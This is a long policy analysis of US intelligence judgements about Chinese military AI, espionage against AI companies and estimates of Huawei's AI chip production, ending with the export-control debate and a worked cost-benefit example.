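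The department's summary refers to accelerating work on military AI, but the later details are more modest. At the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, Chinese firms displayed drones and a model of a two-seat fighter designed to control other aircraft. The department judged that the advertised AI features were either hopes for the future or modest abilities for narrow tasks. Chinese firms also advertised unmanned systems that they said used AI to navigate and coordinate, but these generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

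There is better evidence that AI has actually been used for hacking. The department says hackers linked to the Chinese state have used it to scout networks, trick people into giving access and refine the commands they run. ODNI also reported that pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but it didn't attribute those accounts to the armed forces.

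The PLA's larger ambition is "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and data analysis are used throughout the force. The department wrote that the PLA was still working out the theory and doctrine for this, and was experimenting with different systems throughout 2024. China's policy of military-civil fusion uses research grants, state laboratories, conferences and industrial parks to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. These channels give the PLA a chance to use a new commercial model soon after its release, but it is much harder to establish whether it does so.

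In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, two of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. The paper shows military interest and the ability to adapt a foreign model, but not that any unit used the tool. The model was also well behind the frontier.

That last detail fits a wider view that Beijing puts wide adoption ahead of having the best model. The 2026 threat assessment supports part of this view, citing as evidence of China's strength its adoption of AI at scale, helped by a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and partnerships abroad. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of over 70% for the use of AI devices and agents by 2027. The Washington Times (2025) reported that analysts at Georgetown University had described a pilot programme in Wuhan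 that China intends to spread across the country.

But the evidence doesn't show that Beijing has stopped pursuing frontier AI. The agencies still say it aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies keep releasing models that compete on the hardest tests. A focus on adoption may also be a response to the chip shortage, in which case it could change if China obtained more chips.

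### Spying on AI companies

Theft can narrow the gap without any improvement in Chinese research, so the agencies treat it as part of the threat. ODNI wrote that up to 80% of American economic espionage cases as of 2021 involved Chinese entities. That figure covers all industries and doesn't measure how much AI technology China obtained. In 2024, the Defense Department listed AI among China's targets and described a network of private companies and individuals that stole information while hiding the government's role.

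The FBI's most concrete evidence is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'* reports that a former CIA officer later told senators Ding had used the technology to build a company. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. In 2024 it joined the FBI and allied agencies in urging organisations to protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft by attackers in general.

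Former officials have used stronger language than serving ones. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that Chinese espionage had been "instrumental" in the country's economic and military rise (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*). In July 2026 other former officials testified that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). These witnesses know the subject well, but they no longer speak for their agencies.

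The CIA's leaders have mostly talked about priorities. In Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), Deputy Director Michael Ellis said the agency wanted to help American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in areas such as AI and chips. Two months later he acknowledged that the intelligence agencies had not monitored technological and economic targets well enough, according to The Washington Times. He was still calling for different intelligence targets and a more technical workforce in September 2026, MeriTalk reported. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons", The Record reported. The comparison shows how seriously he takes AI, but it is not an estimate of China's capabilities.

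### The CIA's briefings for American companies

On 8 December 2026, Warren Strobel reported in The Washington Post that the CIA had begun sharing top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI with American developers. According to one current and two former officials, a new CIA unit tells the companies where China is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. Two of the officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients.

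TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or did not respond. The current official said Congress knew about the programme. Stan's *China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it was "gravely concerned" and accused American agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets.

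The programme would depart from a long-standing policy. American agencies have collected intelligence on foreign technology for decades, and during the Cold War the CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to defence contractors. But presidents did not want spies to steal one company's secrets for another's profit, partly because this would favour some American firms over others. President Barack Obama banned collection for that purpose in 2014, and President Joe Biden repeated the principle in a 2022 order on electronic surveillance. The CIA declined to explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order. A warning that Chinese spies want a company's model weights would resemble the cyber briefings agencies already give, but a description of how a Chinese rival trains its models would be harder to reconcile with the ban.

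The briefings could also affect future assessments. American AI companies know a great deal about Chinese models, and the agencies use information from the private sector. Some of these companies lobby for or against chip controls. If a company repeats to officials what the CIA told it, the officials could mistake one piece of intelligence for two independent ones.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

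Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 also requires the Defense Department to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. A company qualifies if the PLA or certain other state bodies own or control it, or if it contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion, for example by taking part in a state research programme with military aims.

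The second test is broad. A federal judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI in September 2025 partly because the Chinese government had given the company a technology status and because its products have military uses. Being listed therefore doesn't prove that a company builds weapons or takes orders from the PLA.

The list has narrower effects than Commerce's Entity List. It bars the Defense Department from contracting with listed companies and, from June 2027, from buying their products through others. It doesn't impose an export licence requirement, but it can deter investors and customers.

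Tencent, which develops AI models as well as games and social media, was added to the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies in January 2025 and called this a mistake. In October 2025 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told Congress in a letter that the search company Baidu and Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models, also belonged on the list. In February 2026 the department posted a new list that included both companies, then withdrew it the same day. Alibaba denies that it is a military company. The withdrawal suggests that someone in the government objected to the contents or the timing, but the department gave no explanation, so it is unclear who objected or whether the concern was the evidence or relations with Beijing.

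### How the agencies reach a judgement

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2025) told senators that its assessment drew on secret collection, open sources, private-sector information and its analysts' expertise. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the director's office, coordinates the work. For a typical estimate, the council circulates a draft, the agencies argue over the wording, and any agency that still disagrees can record a dissent. Gabbard (2026) told the House in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that the 2026 assessment contained the agencies' views and not her own.

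The National Intelligence Council's independence is disputed. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed its two most senior officials after it contradicted the administration about a Venezuelan gang. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence, and her critics accused her of the same. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the council's judgements on China, but analysts who saw them happen may have become more cautious about dissenting.

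Intelligence analysts also distinguish between probability, which is how likely they think something is, and confidence, which is how good they think their evidence is. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that COVID-19 more likely came from a research-related incident than from nature. ODNI included this judgement in its assessment two months later but left out the words "low confidence". The passages on AI in the 2025 and 2026 assessments don't give confidence levels either.

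CAISI's results are easier to check than intelligence assessments because CAISI can run a model again and publish a margin of error. An analyst who wants to know whether the PLA plans to use a model for targeting may have an intercepted message, a procurement notice and a general's speech, all of which could be misleading. Better tests of the model wouldn't help the analyst much with that question.

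### The missile gap

When evidence is thin, an agency's interests can affect how it fills the gaps. The best-known American example is the missile gap of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. American agencies had seen Soviet missile tests but didn't know how many missiles the Soviets were deploying. In August 1960 they agreed on a joint estimate but not on its central numbers:

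| Agency | Soviet missiles by mid-1961 | By mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The Air Force ran America's bombers and most of its long-range missiles, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more money. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget. Each service had to guess how fast Soviet factories were working and chose an assumption that suited it, though this doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest.

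Photographs from the new Corona spy satellites settled most of the argument. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still dissented with a figure of about 50. The real number was only a handful, and the United States had been ahead throughout.

Today's departments also have different stakes in how dangerous Chinese AI looks, but satellite images are less likely to settle the argument. They can help count data centres, as Corona's images helped count launch sites, but they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a chatbot or plan a missile strike.

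There is also no public evidence that intelligence agencies disagree about Chinese AI. The 2025 assessment attributes its judgement on the origins of COVID-19 to the CIA alone, but neither that assessment nor the 2026 one attributes a judgement on AI to a single agency or records a dissent. Bessent and Lutnick quarrelled over policy, and the accounts of it don't describe rival intelligence estimates. The agencies may agree, or they may keep their disagreements in classified versions. In 1960 the conflicting missile numbers were in a top-secret document that the government didn't release until decades later.

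## Estimating China's supply of AI chips

In June 2025 the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Six months later, White House officials reportedly expected it to make a few million in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates the totals at about 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026.

An export control works only if the buyer lacks a good substitute, so the effect of restricting Nvidia's sales to China depends partly on how many AI chips Chinese factories can make. If they could meet all domestic demand, blocking those sales would reduce Nvidia's revenue and change little else. But every shipment that Washington allows or fails to stop adds a lot to China's compute if the factories can meet only a small part of that demand. Chinese companies can also import chips, rent them abroad or smuggle them, so an estimate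 of China's supply has to include these sources as well as Huawei's production.

### Wafers and yield

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month with its most advanced methods by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Only a fairly small share of those wafers went to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, because smaller phone processors were more profitable.

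Phone processors are a better business largely because of yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly over a wafer, so a large die is much more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same calculation gives about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Real yields may be higher, since a chipmaker can switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the rest. Still, Huawei probably chose a smaller die for its newer chip so that more of the dies would work, even though this made the chip less powerful.

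The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, and people often confuse dies with chips. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had illegally obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Yet a report from Nvidia to the US government, reviewed by The Wire China, cited a stockpile of 2 to 3 million *chips*.

Production is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, JP Morgan estimated that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips. A new production line therefore adds few chips in its first year.

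### Memory

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. A 910C uses eight stacks. Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese buyers had acquired 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. The 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

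Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. They also expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, so they predicted that Huawei's output would fall. Output rose instead because Huawei designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It appears to use slower memory that CXMT can make in large amounts. This memory is adequate when a model is reading a prompt but less suitable when it is writing the answer. A second version, the 950DT, has faster memory.

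Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The last row is the weakest, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Its analysts looked for unusual revenue jumps at two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle memory, and assumed the extra money came from HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte.

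The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high for 2026. In October, CXMT was reportedly planning to start making HBM3E, an advanced type, although only 20–30% of its output worked (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). As of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about seven times what it had been a year earlier, but the company attributed the growth to more capacity and high prices for memory in general (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Those prices may discourage CXMT from switching wafers to HBM.

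The shortage has affected customers. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20–50% within two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). A week later, Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

Analysts disagree about whether memory is the main bottleneck. A China specialist at the Brookings Institution told a House committee that the main short-term limit was the capacity to make advanced processor dies (Chan 2026). SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November, which supports his view. The best evidence for memory is a 2025 report by Patel and colleagues that Beijing asked Washington during trade talks to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to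 lithography machines. The bottleneck may have shifted since then. The answer affects policy because the United States controls memory and chipmaking machines under separate rules.

### Converting Huawei chips into Nvidia chips

Analysts usually express compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 with the same processing speed as the H200, which has better memory. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits where it can. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit calculations natively, so Epoch AI uses 16 bits for it. Dividing the chip's TPP of 12,032 by 16 gives a speed of 752 trillion operations per second.

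- Ascend 950: 1,000 / 1,979 = 0.505 of an H100
- Ascend 910C: 752 / 989 = 0.76 of an H100

Huawei's estimated production in 2026 consists of 1,070,000 chips from the 950 series and 430,000 910Cs:

- 1,070,000 × 0.505 = about 540,000
- 430,000 × 0.76 = about 327,000

Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide about as much computing power as 870,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the figure at 880,000 and estimates that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much total computing power.

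The conversion probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because it uses theoretical speeds. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, while the calculation above assumes 76%. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

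Chinese companies other than Huawei also supply AI chips. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, planned to deliver 500,000 in 2026. Chan cites the market research firm IDC's finding that Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese-made AI chips sold in China in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces 80% of China's AI compute, perhaps because its chips are more powerful than its rivals'. If Huawei's share is 80%, China's total production in 2026 is equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s.

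### Imported, rented and smuggled chips

Nvidia sold about 1 million H20s to China in 2024, according to a report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki. Each has about 15% of an H100's processing speed, so together they had the processing power of about 150,000 H100s. The 879,868 H200-class chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would have added much more, about as much processing power as Huawei's entire production for the year, but few of them reached China.

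Chinese companies also rent chips in overseas data centres, which supply about 30% of the AI compute available to them, according to an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress projected that this rented capacity would equal about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 and, without new restrictions, 2.8 million a year later. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s in total. That figure covers all the chips in use, including those from earlier years, so it can't be added to Huawei's annual production.

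Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because buyers and sellers both hide the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling would hardly matter at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would rival Huawei's 2024 shipments, which Patel and colleagues put at 507,000 mostly weaker chips.

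The categories also overlap. A chip that Nvidia legally sells to a Malaysian data centre may first be rented to a Chinese customer and later smuggled into China. An analyst who adds the chips in rental contracts to those in suspicious shipments could count it twice.

### Kessler's estimate and its rivals

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Lawmakers were worried that China was gaining ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Kessler warned against taking "a false sense of security" from the low figure, because China was investing heavily and "catching up quickly". That week David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that China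 was only three to six months behind in AI, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. The two statements are compatible because Sacks was referring to models and Kessler to chips.

In December, officials explained Trump's decision to allow H200 sales with a very different view of Huawei. According to an unnamed source quoted by Bloomberg, they had concluded that CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system of linked chips, performed as well as Nvidia's comparable NVL72, and that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* notes that earlier forecasts were for only a few hundred thousand chips in 2025.

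The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) disputed these findings in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, pointed out that CloudMatrix uses 384 chips and Nvidia's system only 72. A country short of chips can't build many systems that large. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even under assumptions very generous to Huawei, the company could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its own.

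| Source | Date | Huawei chips in 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | 200,000 at most | |
| Nvidia's report to the government | 2025 | 1 million | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| White House officials | December 2025 | | "A few million" 910Cs |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 400,000 (high case: 800,000) | 1 million (high case: 2 million) |
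| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Kessler's figure of 200,000 now looks about four times too low, and Patel and colleagues called it "significantly off the mark". Huawei doesn't publish its production, so the later numbers are estimates too, but two research groups arrived at nearly the same number. Commerce may have counted only what Chinese factories could make by themselves. Much of Huawei's production in 2025 used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and an estimate that left these out would have been much lower. Kessler's short answer doesn't make clear whether he meant only domestic production.

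The White House officials' estimate, by contrast, was too high. Huawei planned to make only about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, and Epoch AI puts the number at 430,000. The officials may have confused dies with chips, since Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

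Each error supported the argument its source was making at the time. In June, the Commerce Department was reassuring Congress that the controls worked, and in December officials were defending a decision to loosen them. Nvidia's high figures supported its request to sell in China. The missile estimates of 1960 followed a similar pattern, which doesn't prove dishonesty in either case.

Kessler's mistake also matters less for policy than its size suggests, because China could not replace Nvidia with either 200,000 or 800,000 910C chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 800,000 would amount to about 5% of the compute Nvidia produced in 2025. On the same basis, 200,000 would amount to a little over 1%.

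### Two uses for a low estimate

Supporters of export controls argue that withholding American chips works if China can't make enough of its own. According to Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given it more compute that year than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029.

Opponents of export controls can also base their case on a low estimate of China's chip supply. Jensen Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, which is only plausible if China doesn't have plenty of good domestic chips.

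Nvidia's report to the government, by contrast, warned that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand" and that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China. The two arguments are consistent only if Huawei is weak now but would grow quickly without competition. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher quoted by The Wire China, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could produce so many chips itself. He thinks that there are good arguments against export controls but that Nvidia hasn't made them.

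Chan argues that American export controls slow China's AI now but may speed up its chip industry later, because they have pushed Beijing to replace imports throughout the supply chain. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41% by 2025. Market share is an imperfect measure of the industry's progress, however. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, but by then Nvidia was selling very little there.

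### Beijing's instructions on Nvidia chips

The argument for keeping China dependent assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy American chips, but its record is mixed. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Press reports in August said that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had also discouraged purchases. Chinese leaders had reportedly taken offence when Lutnick said that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

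Within days of Trump's approval of H200 sales to China in December 2025, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. Because the H200 is much faster than the H20, its rejection would count against McGuire's view that refusing the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its own chipmakers at the time, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

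Chinese agencies then took conflicting positions on H200 imports. In January 2026, customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. Later that month, the industry and commerce ministries reportedly approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, while the planning commission was still deciding on the conditions. In November, Beijing was still withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. Those chips were equivalent to about two thirds of Huawei's production for the year.

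The disagreement makes sense, since Chinese AI companies need compute now and Huawei needs customers. Beijing seems to want the foreign memory that Huawei needs to build chips, and to be wary of finished chips that compete with Huawei's. This would explain its requests more simply than the possibility that it is holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

China's goal of self-reliance doesn't seem to depend much on what the United States allows. In 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, China set out to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry, and it restricted Nvidia purchases even when the United States permitted them. US policy has more effect on how fast China reaches self-reliance and how much it costs.

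The November 2026 rule may increase that speed in some ways and reduce it in others. It restricts rented chips and also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made in foreign factories. Shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell by 20% on the day the rule took effect, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reported that by 1 December, shares in Huawei's suppliers and in makers of chipmaking equipment were rising because investors expected Chinese AI companies to buy more domestic chips.

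## Why officials draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence

Officials can see China's shortage of AI chips as a reason to withhold American chips or to sell them. Even those who agree about the shortage disagree about how soon a small lead in AI could become decisive, and about what Beijing and Huawei will do if Washington cuts them off. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes the dispute as one about "timelines and predictions", which benchmark scores and chip counts can inform but can't settle.

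### The case for restriction

Hegseth, Rubio and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, joined Bessent in arguing for tighter controls in front of Trump in November. Elon Musk supported them when Trump phoned him, according to Caputo and Curi's sources. Both parties in the Senate lean the same way. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said of chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut", in a hearing transcribed by Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. With the unstated steps filled in, their argument runs:

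1. The best AI depends on compute, because developers need chips to train large models, run experiments and serve users.
2. China can't make enough good chips or buy them elsewhere, so American controls limit its total.
3. With less compute, Chinese developers stay behind.
4. Being ahead matters more as recursive self-improvement approaches.
5. Chips that reach China in the meantime keep working for years, so Washington can't win the lead back by tightening controls later.

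David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former National Security Council official, calls compute the factor most likely to be decisive. Critics of this view usually cite DeepSeek. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the company matched OpenAI's o1 model with a fraction of the compute, which led some people to conclude that frontier AI doesn't need huge numbers of chips. But more efficient methods also let developers with more chips do more. If two developers adopt a method that halves the compute needed for training, the one with ten times as many chips can still train ten times as much. American developers can also copy the methods that DeepSeek publishes.

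The link between compute and the lead is harder to defend. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, but only level with China in AI models. If compute were the main constraint, such a large hardware advantage should have produced a lead of more than a few months.

Supporters of controls can reply that Chinese developers were using American compute all along. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) describes how Chinese developers also rented chips abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The small gap between American and Chinese models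 could therefore mean either that controls don't slow China much or that the United States has barely enforced them. A few years of strict enforcement would help show which is right, but officials have to decide before they see the result.

### What recursive self-improvement changes

Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. At the far end, models would build their successors without human help, which isn't possible yet but may be close.

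The number of skilled researchers currently limits how fast a developer can work. If AI systems could do the research, a developer could add researchers by adding chips, and each better model would make the next one easier to build. An advantage in compute would then compound. Faster progress would also mean that a developer the same number of months behind would have a larger gap in ability to close.

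But the follower would speed up too, half a year later. The leader gains something lasting only if it uses those months to extend its lead or secure another advantage, such as a military one. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarises the hope among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people) would begin a "hundred-year dynasty". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts this. He accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Supporters of restriction haven't given a detailed answer.

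Officials may also want a lead because it gives developers time to work on AI's risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that developers should slow down so that this work could keep up. According to Rhodium Group, the implication for chips is that if American developers slow down, the United States keeps its position only if China slows down too. A six-month lead would allow at most six months of extra caution. Even an official who doesn't expect a lead to bring lasting dominance could value each of those months highly.

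Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting them, just as Nvidia has one in selling to them.

The claim that delay is irreversible is true of chips that buyers own or smuggle. It is only partly true of rented chips, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer at any time, though the customer keeps any models it has already trained.

### The case for selling

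Jensen Huang has largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips is good for American security, according to Caputo and Curi. Huang's version doesn't call for unrestricted trade. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he said that the world's AI should run on American technology, but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The argument goes:

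1. Controls hand Huawei a protected market and speed up China's chip industry.
2. Sales of older chips keep Chinese developers working with Nvidia's hardware and software, which holds Huawei back.
3. China's dependence gives Washington something to withhold in a later dispute.
4. Tighter controls invite retaliation, especially over rare earths, the metals that go into magnets for cars, weapons and electronics.
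5. Recursive self-improvement is another step in the normal development of AI, so a few months' lead isn't worth these costs.

The claim about Huawei has some support. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. But Huawei is short of factory capacity and memory rather than customers. Controls can encourage investment in both, though the effect takes years, and Beijing's push for self-reliance began long before the controls.

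Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy American chips is an even bigger problem for the claim about dependence. The claim also conflicts with the fear of retaliation. China will worry about losing access to American chips only if it believes Washington would cut it off. If Washington is too afraid of retaliation to restrict chips now, Beijing has good reason to doubt that it would restrict them later. The Cipher Brief also cites critics who warn that American companies could end up financing the Chinese AI that replaces them.

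Chinese companies' dependence on American chips would be more useful to the US government if they rented the chips from American cloud providers instead of buying them. The government could then cut off access by ordering a provider to close an account, whereas it can't recall an H200 that is already in China.

The premise about retaliation is the best supported. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to the affiliates of listed companies. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and in November both governments suspended their measures for a year. In June 2026 China put ten American entities, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on its own export control list. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, it also barred 46 American companies from government procurement in response to the Pentagon labelling Chinese technology companies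 as military. The Pentagon's list is far weaker than an export ban, so Beijing retaliates against milder measures too. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, which gives it the means to retaliate.

It is less certain how much China would retaliate against a new chip control. After the November rule, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That left room for negotiation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Waldvogel and colleagues that he doubted there would be much reaction, and that the more influential parts of the Chinese government want to wean the country off Nvidia anyway. If he is right, tighter controls carry less risk than Lutnick feared, but selling chips also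 creates less dependence than Huang hopes.

Export controls also have domestic costs. American Action Forum says they raise compliance costs and, if allies don't adopt similar rules, let foreign companies take the business American suppliers lose. Critics cited by Asia Society say nobody has clearly defined or measured the security gained in return.

### A worked example

One way to compare the arguments is to put them into a single sum:

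value of a control = (months of delay × value of a month) − (chance of retaliation × loss from it) − lost dependence

Suppose two officials are considering the same export control. "Months of delay" means how long the control holds China back. The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary points.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Months of delay | 6 | 3 |
| Chance of retaliation | 20% | 50% |
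| Loss if China retaliates | 100 | 100 |
| Lost dependence | 10 | 20 |

If each month of delay is worth 10 points:

- Official A: (6 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) − 10 = +30
- Official B: (3 × 10) − (0.5 × 100) − 20 = −40

A favours the control and B opposes it. Suppose both think recursive self-improvement is close and raise the value of a month to 30 points. B's result becomes 90 − 50 − 20 = +20, so B now favours the control too, with the same beliefs about Huawei and Beijing as before. A favours the control when a month is worth more than 5 points, and B when it is worth more than about 23, so they disagree only when the value is between 5 and about 23.

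Better evidence on a single question might not end the dispute. If a month of delay is again worth 10, and B concludes from new data that the control would delay China by six months rather than three, B's total rises to −10, which is still a reason to oppose the control. The total is also −10 if B instead changes only the estimate of retaliation to match A's. It becomes positive, at +20, only if B changes both beliefs.

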